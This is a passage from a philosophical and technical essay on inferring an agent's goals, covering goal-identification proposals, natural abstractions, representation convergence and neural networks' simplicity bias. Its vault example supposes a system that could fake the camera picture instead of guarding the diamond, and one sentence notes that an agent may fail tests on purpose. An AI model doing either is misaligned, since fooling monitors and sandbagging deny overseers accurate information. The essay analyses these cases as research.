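This assumption handles occasional slips but not systematic ones. If the collector makes the expected choice 95% of the time, each green gem it leaves at dusk is 19 times as probable if it wants green gems only in daylight as if it wants them at all hours. Three such gems multiply the odds of the daylight-only goal by 6,859, and the observer soon concludes that a lamp would not help the collector get what it wants.

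Real systems raise the same difficulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that had to cross a grid to a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. One could say that the model slightly wants keys, or that it wants only the goal square and keys distract it. An observer who assumes the model plans almost perfectly will prefer the first reading, while one who expects it to make mistakes may prefer the second.

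### Reading the agent's code

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which knowing the agent's internal workings helps identify its goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which Bob can beat only if he has two particular cards. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the cards.

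Her code could settle the matter. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and a brain has no labelled variables.

In the grid experiment, the researchers trained probes, small models that read information from a network's internal activity, to recover a rough map of where the language model placed itself and the goal. This map helps separate mistaken beliefs from unusual goals. If the model moves the wrong way and its map places the goal in that direction, it probably has the ordinary goal and a bad map. But the researchers had told the model its goal, so they knew what to look for. Training a probe to identify an unknown goal requires examples of systems that someone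 has already classified by their goals, and those classifications depend on normative assumptions too.

### Rewarding skill as well as brevity

Under every degenerate reading, the collector also gets no credit for skill. Several proposals therefore score a goal partly by how competently the agent pursues it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a goal by how well one can predict the agent's choices by assuming that the agent is optimising that goal. The score includes no penalty for length, so the greedy pair's reward, which is built to fit the agent's behaviour, scores perfectly unless the list of candidate goals excludes it. The measure also compares the agent with policies at every level of success, from lowest to highest, so a goal and its opposite get the same score.

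Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, adds the missing penalty in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The idea is to look for a goal that the agent pursues well and that isn't contrived. In a simplified version that holds the agent's world model fixed,

score of a goal = cost of the cheapest policy that achieves it at least as well − cost of stating the goal.

Here a program's "complexity" means its length plus a penalty for computing time. Suppose a program needs a complexity of at least 5,000 bits to match a collector that skilfully finds green gems in difficult mazes, while a program that stands still needs 10. All the figures here are invented.

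| Candidate goal | Cost of the goal | Cheapest policy that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take green gems | 30 | 5,000 | 4,970 |
| Do exactly what this collector does | 5,020 | 5,000 | −20 |
| Nothing (reward always 0) | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Avoid green gems | 31 | 10 | −21 |

The sensible goal is strongly favored, even over its opposite, because an agent that wanted to avoid green gems would find it much easier to stand still than to run through mazes and pick them up. This is the best answer so far to Armstrong and Mindermann. It assumes that agents tend to be good at getting what they want, which is a normative assumption but a much weaker one than near-perfect rationality.

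Without the penalty for computing time, "try every plan and keep the one that yields the most green gems" would be a short program that matches the collector's skill, and the sensible goal would lose most of its advantage. Kosoy's basic definition uses program length alone, but Kosoy expects to replace it with a measure suited to agents with limited computing power.

It is also unclear how precisely the score identifies a goal. Kosoy accepts that a rock has no canonical goal but expects the inferred goal to become stable for highly capable agents. A first conjecture along these lines was false as stated, though other versions may hold. The inference should be most accurate for an agent that pursues its goal perfectly, but anyone who wants to serve that agent could copy it instead of inferring its goal. For a less capable agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing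 it more skilfully than the agent does.

A method that Rajcic and Søgaard discuss tries to measure ability separately. It tests what the agent can do in controlled conditions, then compares its behaviour with its best possible performance. If the collector can't sort colours at dusk even in a test, the green gems it leaves at dusk are no evidence about what it wants. But the test shows inability only if the collector was trying, and an agent may have reasons to fail on purpose.

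*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* takes a different approach. Energy is useful for almost any goal, so a machine that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would both gather it. The paper proposes to measure intelligence by success at acquiring such widely useful resources, and then to treat the remaining differences between equally intelligent agents, such as what they eventually manufacture, as their goals. But which differences look natural depends on how we describe the agents, so we still have to choose a language.

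None of these measures helps much to break the ties between green and grue or between the diamond and its picture. Kosoy's score applies to the whole policy, including what the collector will do in 2040, which the observer doesn't know. If we apply it only to the record so far, both goals score the same for skill and differ only in how long they take to state.

### Simplicity as a clue to origins

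Somebody gives little to charity, always in public, and mostly to charities that achieve nothing. They may want to help the poor and be bad at it in several unrelated ways, or they may want to look generous. Many people would believe the second explanation because it is shorter, but it isn't obvious why a shorter explanation should be more likely to be true of a person.

The simplest goal would be the right one if the process that makes agents produced simple goals more often than complicated ones. Imagine a workshop that generates control programs by coin toss and sells every one that sorts a test tray of gems correctly. A program 20 bits longer than another comes out about a millionth as often. A buyer who prefers the shorter explanation of a collector is then relying on how often the workshop produces each program. The choice of language is no longer arbitrary either, because the relevant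 language is the one the workshop writes its programs in.

This is the strongest reason to expect simplicity to predict what an agent will do in new cases. It also suggests how to choose a prior for methods like Oesterheld's (2016), which uses Bayes' theorem to extract utility functions from agents that are part of a simulated physical world. The prior should reflect how often that world's processes produce agents with each utility function.

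But the argument depends on the process that produced the goal, and few such processes resemble coin tossing. A human designer writes "green" because a customer asked for green gems, even if another goal would be shorter. Evolution selects for reproduction, but Armstrong and Mindermann are certain that human goals are different. For a neural network, the relevant fact is how often training produces each function, and training may or may not favour functions with short programs.

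### Simplicity as a rule for useful description

On another view, a goal is part of a model of the agent, and a good model is short and predicts well. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) takes a similar approach, treating an agent *as if* it were trying to make some event as probable as possible. The description "it wants green gems" lets us predict what the skilful collector will do in a maze we have never seen, and it takes 30 bits, while a full list of the collector's moves would take thousands. The description is shorter whether or not anything inside the collector corresponds to a want.

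Kosoy defends talk of human values in a similar way. The sun has no exact centre of mass, since it isn't clear which particles belong to it, but astronomers use the idea without trouble. Likewise, anyone who asks whether a machine is good for people is already treating people as having fairly definite values, so it makes sense to look for the best model that treats them that way.

A model can be good for one purpose and bad for another. The love of green gems and its sign-reversed version predict the collector equally well, so a forecaster may use whichever is more convenient. A helper has to choose between them, because they call for opposite kinds of help. A defender of this view can say that we choose the first because we want to help and it treats the collector as at least somewhat rational. That seems right to me, but it means that a preference for charitable readings, rather than simplicity,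 is breaking the tie.

### When there is nothing to discover

Suppose the collector's circuit puts 1 volt on a wire when it detects a green gem and 0 volts otherwise, and its arm takes a gem when the voltage is high. Without changing the circuit, an engineer could measure the same wire from a different reference point and record 0 volts for green gems and −1 volt for the rest. If "really loves green gems and maximises" and "really hates them and minimises" differ only in the labels we give to such a wire, there is no further fact that a tiebreaker could help us discover.

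*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes the milder claim that people have beliefs, but there may be limits to how exactly anyone can specify their content. An example is the belief of someone who arrives at the office without a keycard and says they left it at home. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

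The obvious objection is that people seem to know whether they love or hate something, and the two feel quite different. But if feelings count as evidence, the two readings of a person explain the outward behaviour equally well, but not all the evidence. I find the argument from labels convincing for a simple circuit.

In the vault example, the outcome goal and the reading goal lead to different actions once the system can deceive the camera, so there is a fact about which one the system would follow, even if nobody can observe it yet. Rather than guessing, Bellot and colleagues suggest working out every action an agent might take given what its behaviour has revealed. For the vault system, those actions include both guarding the diamond and faking its picture.

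## Do natural abstractions break the tie without a language?

Every tiebreaker based on description length requires a language for the descriptions. John Wentworth starts instead from what makes a concept useful. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different minds in the same environment converge on the same high-level concepts. If "green" is one of those concepts and "grue" is not, an observer could prefer the green goal without first choosing a language or universal machine.

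### Summaries that many minds would use

An abstraction here is a small summary of a large system. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner) gives the example of a computer. Nobody could follow every electron, but the voltages at various points on the computer's chips predict nearly everything a user cares about, and the logic of the program predicts almost as much with far fewer variables.

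Most possible summaries are useless, and minds in the same world tend to need the same useful ones. A mouse running from a cat has to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It doesn't need to know the position of each hair, because noise wipes out any effect of the hairs before it reaches the mouse. An animal with different aims would still need to know the cat's position.

The information that survives the noise usually exists in many copies. You can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, by dividing the average velocity of the atoms there by their distance from the axle. Information about a single atom's thermal motion exists only at that atom. Different minds may track the gear's speed, mass or temperature, but hardly any will track that atom.

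Natural abstractions resemble Lewis's natural properties, but include artefacts such as cars. The hypothesis also predicts that any sufficiently general mind could learn any natural abstraction from a few examples, just as somebody who has never seen snow, and so lacks the concept, should be able to pick it up.

### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns part of this into theorems. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make exactly the same predictions about them. Each agent uses a latent variable to explain what the parts have in common, but their variables may differ. The paper asks when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses.

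The answer depends on two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know the variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent. If a die has an unknown bias, early rolls help to predict later ones, but they stop helping once we know the bias.
- *Redundancy*: each part alone is enough to work out the variable. Any small patch of a photographed bicycle frame shows what colour the frame is.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. It can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are independent.

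The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. In a simple case, the redundant variable R is either "yes" or "no". Given some value of the mediator, R is "yes" with some probability q. X₁ and X₂ each determine R, and they are independent given the mediator, so the probability that X₁ gives "yes" and X₂ gives "no" is q(1 − q). But X₁ and X₂ can never disagree about R, so q(1 − q) = 0. Therefore q is 0 or 1, which means that the mediator determines R.

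Suppose Alice and Bob have each found a natural latent over the same two parts. Alice's mediates and Bob's is redundant, so Alice's determines Bob's. By the same argument, Bob's determines Alice's. So the two can differ only in their labels, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Alice's natural latent is a function of Bob's variable even if Bob's is only a mediator, and no other kind of variable gives her this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his explanation, which counts as a mediator because nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once it is given. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

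Exact natural latents are rare because they need some quantity that always has the same value in both parts. The theorems therefore allow for errors, measured in bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is almost redundant, since both batches usually have the same one. But if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 6%, the majority in one batch is nearly useless for guessing the majority in the other. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

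The general bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here, that means the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits. A more careful calculation for this case halves that figure.

### A gem cut in half

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss grue gems or guarded diamonds, so the applications that follow are worked out here from their theorems.

Suppose somebody cuts a gem in two and sends the halves to different jewellers. Both halves have the gem's colour, but each has its own scratches. The colour is a natural latent because we can learn it from either half and the scratches on the two halves are independent. If each half also comes with a certificate stating whether anybody observed the gem before 2040, the natural latent is the colour together with what the certificate states.

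Suppose both jewellers write their reports in the language of Goodman's imaginary speaker, giving "grue" or "bleen" and the date. The translation is reversible, so each report still contains the same facts, and the reports are just as independent given those facts. The natural latent is therefore unchanged. This is an advance on description length, where a change of language could reverse the odds.

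But a definition that doesn't depend on labels also doesn't favour "green" over "grue". The pair of colour and date has four possible values. "Green" groups two of them together and "grue" groups a different two, and the theorems identify the four-valued variable without ranking the ways of grouping its values. Chan and colleagues describe the same gap with the gear. A mind could track the gear's speed and temperature separately, or it could track a weighted sum of the two. According to the hypothesis, most minds use the separate quantities, but the mathematics that Chan and colleagues review defines only the shared information as a whole, not how to divide it into quantities.

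Without the certificates, green is more natural than grue, because a piece of a gem shows the gem's colour but not when somebody first observed it. If the date is equally likely to fall on either side of 2040, a jeweller who sees one half still lacks a full bit of information about whether the gem is grue. So colour is a natural latent over the halves and grue is not. Scorzato's remark that nobody can recognise a grue gem without the records of its discovery has a similar basis. An observer of the collector therefore has some reason to expect the green goal, provided that agents tend to want natural things, which Lewis also had to assume.

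### Agreeing on the predictions first

The theorems compare agents who already make the same predictions, but people who argue about green and grue make different ones. Suppose a newly discovered mineral might be green or blue. Let X₁ be the colour of a stone first seen in 2030, and X₂ the colour of one first seen in 2050. A believer in green expects the two stones to match, while a believer in grue expects them to differ.

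Each believer has a natural latent. For the first it is whether the mineral is green or blue, and for the second it is whether the mineral is grue or bleen. In either model, each stone alone reveals the latent, and once we know the latent, the other stone adds no information. So "green" is natural in one model and "grue" in the other. The theorem that would make the two latents equivalent assumes that both models make the same predictions about the two stones, but the believers disagree about those predictions. The same is true of two observers who expect different moves from the collector in 2040.

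If the believers considered only stones first seen before 2040, their predictions would agree, but green and grue would be the same variable. The two conditions depend only on probabilities, so variables that agree with probability one satisfy them equally well.

The vault's two goals are tied in the same way for as long as the camera is accurate, and a small chance of error hardly matters. Say the diamond's presence and the camera's picture disagree 0.1% of the time. Knowing one of them then leaves an uncertainty about the other of at most

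0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits.

Replacing the diamond with the picture in somebody's model therefore adds at most 0.011 bits to the redundancy error and about twice that to the mediation error. Carol's coin had an error of 0.058 bits, so anyone who accepts that example as a good approximation should accept both the diamond and its picture. The errors are averages, so an unlikely theft adds little to them, even if it matters a lot to the owner.

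### Where to make the cut

If the camera and the diamond disagree often enough to matter, the choice of X₁ and X₂ decides which of them is natural.

Let X₁ be the reading of reliable scales under the pedestal. Let X₂ be the report of a guard who handles the stone every day and also watches the camera's screen. Both reveal whether the diamond is there, but only the guard's report includes what the screen shows. The natural latent is the diamond's presence, and the outcome goal is the one that refers to it.

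Now let X₁ and X₂ be Monday's and Tuesday's footage from the camera alone, and suppose somebody may have taped a photograph over the lens for the whole week. The footage from both days shows the picture but not what is behind it. This time the natural latent is what the camera shows, which favours the reading goal. A vault system with no other sensor would have only this second kind of data.

The choice of cut matters even without thieves or faulty cameras. Take three independent propositions, each as likely to be true as false: the vault's lamp is on (A), its door is open (B), and the diamond is there (C).

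| X₁ | X₂ | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| C and A | C and B | C, the diamond |
| A and C | A and B | A, the lamp |
| C | A and B | None, apart from a constant |

In the first row, both parts include the diamond, and the lamp is unrelated to the door. In the second, the parts share only the lamp. In the third, the parts are independent, so there is nothing for a latent to explain. Each row covers the same three facts, and those facts don't determine which row to use.

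Chan and colleagues illustrate this criticism with two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If the variables are the two positions, you can tell from either one which side the particles are on. Physicists could just as well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then no information appears twice. There may be one right choice of variables in most practical settings, but Chan and colleagues consider this very speculative and note that nobody has a good theory for finding it.

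Wentworth and Lorell assume only that their agents can agree on some way to divide the data. They usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, which suggests a reply to the criticism. Physical influences are local, so distant places affect each other only through whatever lies between them. A variable that mixed the states of five far-apart places would be strange for any creature to use, since creatures don't sense the world in that form. People can relabel things within each place however they like, as the jewellers did, without affecting the natural latents.

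That reply rules out many gerrymandered divisions, but it may rule out too many. Describing a cloud of gas by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it is ordinary physics, even though it mixes every particle with every other. Locality also doesn't break the tie in the vault example. We can divide the vault by place, separating the scales from the guard, or by time, separating Monday's footage from Tuesday's. Both divisions are local, but the first favours the diamond and the second favours its picture.

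### What the theorems leave out

Two agents with equivalent latents may still be unable to translate between them. Chan and colleagues point out that information theory doesn't account for how much computation a translation takes. Suppose Alice's variable is a number, and Bob's is that number scrambled by a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each variable determines the other, so they count as the same latent under the theorems, but translating Bob's into Alice's is infeasible. In the vault example, such a theorem could guarantee that a direct translator exists, but the translator might still be too long or too slow to be favored under the penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered.

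Also, no theorem shows that evolution or training produces minds that use natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between its parts, so it should suit a system that can pass only a little information from one stage to the next. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it should suit a system that must keep working if it loses any single input. These reasons seem sensible to me, but they apply to the picture on the camera as much as to the diamond.

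Some of Chan and colleagues' other complaints are less pressing now. Several earlier results held only at infinite distances, where noise has erased even the information about a gear's speed, but Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds apply to finite systems.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which Abram Demski explains in *Condensation*, approaches concepts by asking how easily someone could use stored information to answer questions. This differs from compression, which can make a file very short but unreadable. The setup is like an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to keep the pile small, so information that several answers share should go in its own notebook to save the clerk from carrying duplicate copies.

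A small example in *elementary condensation* shows how the counting works. A fair coin decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Storing each word separately takes two bits per word, so answering a question about two of the words requires reading four bits. The two words contain only three bits of information, because this method stores their shared topic twice. If the topic has its own notebook, the same question requires only three bits, and every other question also requires the minimum number of bits.

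Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organising the same material must approximately correspond. This is broader than the natural latents result because it covers a whole set of concepts instead of a single shared one. However, some material has no nearly perfect organisation, and the score for how well material is organised doesn't count the computation involved.

The theory also depends on how we choose to divide observations into variables, and Eisenstat seems well aware of this. He avoids calling the starting variables "observables" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Demski suggests thinking of the starting variables as the questions that interest us. In the vault example, an owner who asks about burglary and insurance would have a notebook on the diamond, while someone who asks only what the screen will show tomorrow might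 never need one.

An experiment in *elementary condensation* shows how much the choice matters with real text. It extracted features from the language model GPT-2 small and scored them as notebooks, treating each word position as a separate question. On the first eight words of children's stories, the method found a concept covering all eight positions, roughly "this story begins 'once upon a time there was a'". On random twelve-token stretches of web text, it found practically nothing, and no version beat storing the raw tokens by more than about 0.1 bits. Web text has plenty of structure, but it isn't tied to position in an arbitrary window. *Elementary condensation* suggests that dividing the text into phrases or clauses might work better. It does not test whether two good sets of notebooks agree.

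### What trained networks have in common

Wentworth has said that the natural abstraction hypothesis is mainly an empirical claim. Neural networks are convenient for testing it because researchers can record everything that happens inside them. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*.

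Their test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways for such scores to rise without any real agreement. Larger networks represent each item with more numbers, which inflates some measures of similarity even between unrelated data. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives larger networks more chances of a high score by chance alone. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched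 the pictures, measured how high the scores went by chance, and corrected for it.

Linear centred kernel alignment compares the whole pattern of similarities among all the items. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered its correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

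The overlap is modest. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured it as 0.135 for one vision model and one language model on the original 1,024 items, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.008, and the share of items with the same nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

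Two models may pick the same neighbour in a small collection because it contains nothing better. In a large one, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while the language model might match its caption with one about the same make of car. The overlap held steady only when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection. They think pictures and text share broad categories but organise the things within each category differently.

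*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes both conclusions. It argues that Gröger and colleagues made two comparisons at once, local with global structure and relations with distances. The paper links all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects them, and counts the links that two models share. This agreement also grew with capability, even after the correction for chance, but it weakened when the links had to have similar lengths. So relations may converge across the whole collection, with distances converging less at every scale.

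*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that all these disagreements arise because the measures are tests of different strength. About 88% of the shared links in the spanning trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeats the local one. The fall that Koepke and colleagues observed comes at least partly from comparing neighbours at ever shorter distances. The correction for chance can itself remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They regard convergence on the overall arrangement as an open question.

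Similarity between networks may also come from how people build them rather than from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks, with random settings, were more similar to one another than trained ones. The trained models were similar mostly in how they process their input, and the similarity was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Chan and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with a mathematical task in which networks of the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations.

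The best-supported finding is that capable networks sort things into roughly the same broad groups. This is some evidence for natural abstractions, but the networks learned from pictures and captions that people chose, so they may have converged on human habits of grouping rather than on groups that any mind would find.

It does little to break the tie in the two examples. Every item in these collections dates from before 2040, so a network that sorted gems by grue would give each gem the same neighbours as one that sorted them by green. A diamond and a good glass copy belong to the same broad group of sparkling stones, and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement did not extend to differences within a group.

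### When everybody has both concepts

Suppose the hypothesis is true in its strongest form, so that the vault system, its owner and a visiting alien all have the same concepts. These would include "diamond" and almost certainly "camera image", since anyone who runs a vault needs to know that cameras can mislead. A diamond is natural because its parts and its effects on instruments all carry information about it. An image is similarly natural because the screen, the recording and the guard's memory all hold copies of it.

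Shared concepts would rule out many stranger goals, such as guarding the diamond on weekdays and a glass copy at weekends. They would also make both goals in the vault example easy to state, but that may make the outcome goal only as simple as the reading goal, as happened in the world model whose variables all had names of the same length.

Convergence may not even settle which of the two concepts a given signal stands for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the debate about Platonic representations with the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose a signal inside the system comes on for both real diamonds and perfect pictures of them. It might mean "diamond" and sometimes be wrong, or it might mean "diamond or perfect picture" and always be right. Finding the same signal in a hundred other networks wouldn't help, because it could be read either way in all of them. The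 paper argues that a stronger version of the Platonic representation hypothesis may have to take into account how a system uses its representations to carry out a task.

The hypothesis is more useful to someone who wants to give a system a goal than to someone trying to guess the goal it has. The pointers problem was that the owner's word "diamond" might correspond to nothing in the machine's model. If the word does correspond to something in a simple way, then according to Chan and colleagues, much of the work of getting a machine to pursue human values consists of pointing it at the right concept. An owner who found separate signals for the diamond and the picture could repeat the test with the taped photograph and see which signal the system's plans followed.

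## Does a neural network's own bias supply the language?

Someone buying from the imaginary workshop that makes control programs by coin toss needs to know only how often it produces each kind of program, and doesn't need a theory of simplicity. Neural networks also come from a partly random process. A designer fixes the *architecture*, the plan by which many simple units connect to one another. A computer then sets the *weights*, the adjustable numbers on the connections, at random, and training changes them until the outputs fit the examples. If this process produces green collectors far more often than grue ones, an observer can bet on green by relying on that tendency, the network's inductive bias, instead of choosing a reference machine.

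### Counting functions

Researchers can measure part of this bias before any training by repeatedly drawing random weights and recording which function the network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a network small enough for the same function to turn up more than once. It had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output, and every input and output was either 0 or 1. The inputs can take 2^7 = 128 combinations of values, so each function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

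In ten billion random draws of the network's weights, some functions came up again and again. If all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The *r*-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89*r*), so the most common one accounted for roughly 1% of draws. Extending this curve to all the functions gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed the curve.

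Valle Pérez and colleagues scored each function by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures how well its 128 answers compress when listed in a fixed order. Every function with a high probability was simple by this measure. Functions that could be written as shorter logical expressions also tended to be more probable.

A bound from the theory of program length had led them to expect this:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

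Here P(f) is the chance that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the architecture but not on f. The idea behind it is short. Given a description of the architecture, a computer could in principle work out the probability of every function and give the likelier ones shorter code names. A function with a probability of 1/1,024 would get a name of about 10 bits. The description and the name together specify the function, so if the description takes c bits,

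K(f) ≤ c + log₂(1/P(f)), and therefore P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

Nobody can compute the true K, so researchers have to replace it with something like a compression score, which introduces the constants a and b.

This is only an upper bound, so simple functions may still be rare even though complex ones can't be common. Valle Pérez and colleagues also note that the argument doesn't prove that a network has a bias, only that any bias it does have will follow this pattern.

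Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), suspects that the bound has almost no content. Likelier things can be given shorter names under any distribution, so "simple" may mean little more than "likely". That would be right if c could be any size, but the bound does have content when c is much smaller than the complexities it compares, as it is for a short architecture and functions that take thousands of bits. Green and grue, however, differ by only about 20 bits on an ordinary machine, and an architecture with a reversing device built in would take only about 20 bits more to describe. That difference is too small for the bound to break the tie. Carlsmith finds the experiments more substantive than the theorem because they measure complexity without deriving it from the network's own probabilities.

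### From random weights to trained ones

People train networks instead of drawing random weights until something works, so the counts matter only if training preserves the bias. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares training a network many times from different random starting weights with drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the training examples. The second procedure amounts to applying Bayes' rule with P(f) as the prior. Drawing enough random weights would take far too long, so the paper approximates this procedure with a statistical model that matches very wide networks.

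The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label the test images, but in a million samples from each procedure, the same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability. For the most common labellings, the two procedures' probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. So most of the bias was there before training, and the choice of training method added smaller effects.

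A factor of ten is about 3.3 bits. That is harmless if green leads grue by 20 bits, but it would erase most of the outcome goal's 5-bit lead over the reading goal in the invented language. The test images were also of the same kind as the training images, whereas tied goals favor different behavior in situations that training left out.

The 2018 counts left open whether the bias towards simplicity is what makes networks generalise well, because nobody had a way to weaken the bias and observe the effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found one in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Each unit in a network applies a fixed curve, the *activation function*, to the sum of its inputs. The popular ReLU turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, while the older tanh squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1. In a tanh network, increasing the spread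 of the random weights weakens the bias.

The networks again had seven inputs, with ten layers of 40 tanh units, and were trained on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations. About 2 × 10^19 functions (2^64) fit that training data perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the other 64 combinations. When the target function was simple, networks with a weight spread of 1, which behave much like ReLU networks, did far better than that. Networks with a spread of 8 did markedly worse than those with a spread of 1, and both did badly on very complex targets.

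Even the weaker bias, at a spread of 8, made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. But the number of functions doubles with every extra bit of complexity, so each function's probability has to halve with every bit for all levels of complexity to have the same total probability. At a spread of 1 it did almost exactly that, with P(f) close to 2^−K(f), and the totals were nearly equal. If probability fell slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), functions 100 bits more complex would have about a thousand times as much total probability, because the number of functions would double 100 times while the probability of each halved only 90 times.

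Mingard, Rees and colleagues then predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be, from the formula

P(K | training data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε)^m,

where m is the number of training examples and ε is the error rate of the best functions with complexity K. The predictions matched the trained networks well. For tied goals the second factor is the same, so only the prior counts. They also found that larger weight spreads and more layers made networks worse at recognising digits and photographs, though those systems were too big for the full calculation.

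A prior close to 2^−K(f) has the same form as the Solomonoff prior, with a physical process in place of the reference machine. If this relation held exactly, even for goals that differ by a single clause, a goal that was 20 bits simpler would again be favored by a million to one. A compression score for 128 answers is too coarse to test whether it does.

### The same numbers, the opposite goal

All these counts depend on how somebody has written the inputs, and a single unit is enough to show it. Suppose a collector takes a gem whenever

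w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

is positive. The input x₁ is 1 if the gem is green and 0 if it is blue. The input x₂ is 1 if the gem is "late", meaning that people first observe it in 2040 or afterwards, and 0 otherwise. Training uses early gems only, with a target of +1 for the green ones and −1 for the blue ones, and all three numbers start at zero.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Since x₂ is 0 for every early gem, w₂ never changes. The other two numbers settle at w₁ = 2 and b = −1. A late green gem then scores 2 − 1 = 1 and a late blue one scores −1, so the collector keeps taking green gems.

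If the first input means "grue?" instead of "green?", the numbers in the training data stay the same, because every early green gem is grue and every early blue gem is not. The unit therefore ends up with the same weights.

| Gem | Inputs (green?, late?) | Move | Inputs (grue?, late?) | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early green | 1, 0 | take | 1, 0 | take |
| Early blue | 0, 0 | leave | 0, 0 | leave |
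| Late green | 1, 1 | take | 0, 1 | leave |
| Late blue | 0, 1 | leave | 1, 1 | take |

The same problem arises for learners more complex than this unit. A deep network, or any other learner that received only these numbers, would also get identical training data in the two cases. Its response to the inputs 1, 1 would then apply to a late green gem under one encoding and to a late blue gem under the other.

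Counting random weights gives the same result. Suppose w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from one bell curve centred on zero, and only the units that handle early gems correctly are kept. With the "green?" input, 38.3% of these units follow the green rule for late gems, 33.3% take every late gem and 28.4% take none. No unit follows the grue rule, because it would have to take the early green gem and the late blue gem, which requires (w₁ + b) + (w₂ + b) to be positive, and leave the early blue gem and the late green gem, which requires b + (w₁ + w₂ + b) to be negative. These two sums are equal, so they can't have opposite signs. With the "grue?" input, 38.3% of the units follow the grue rule and none follow the green rule.

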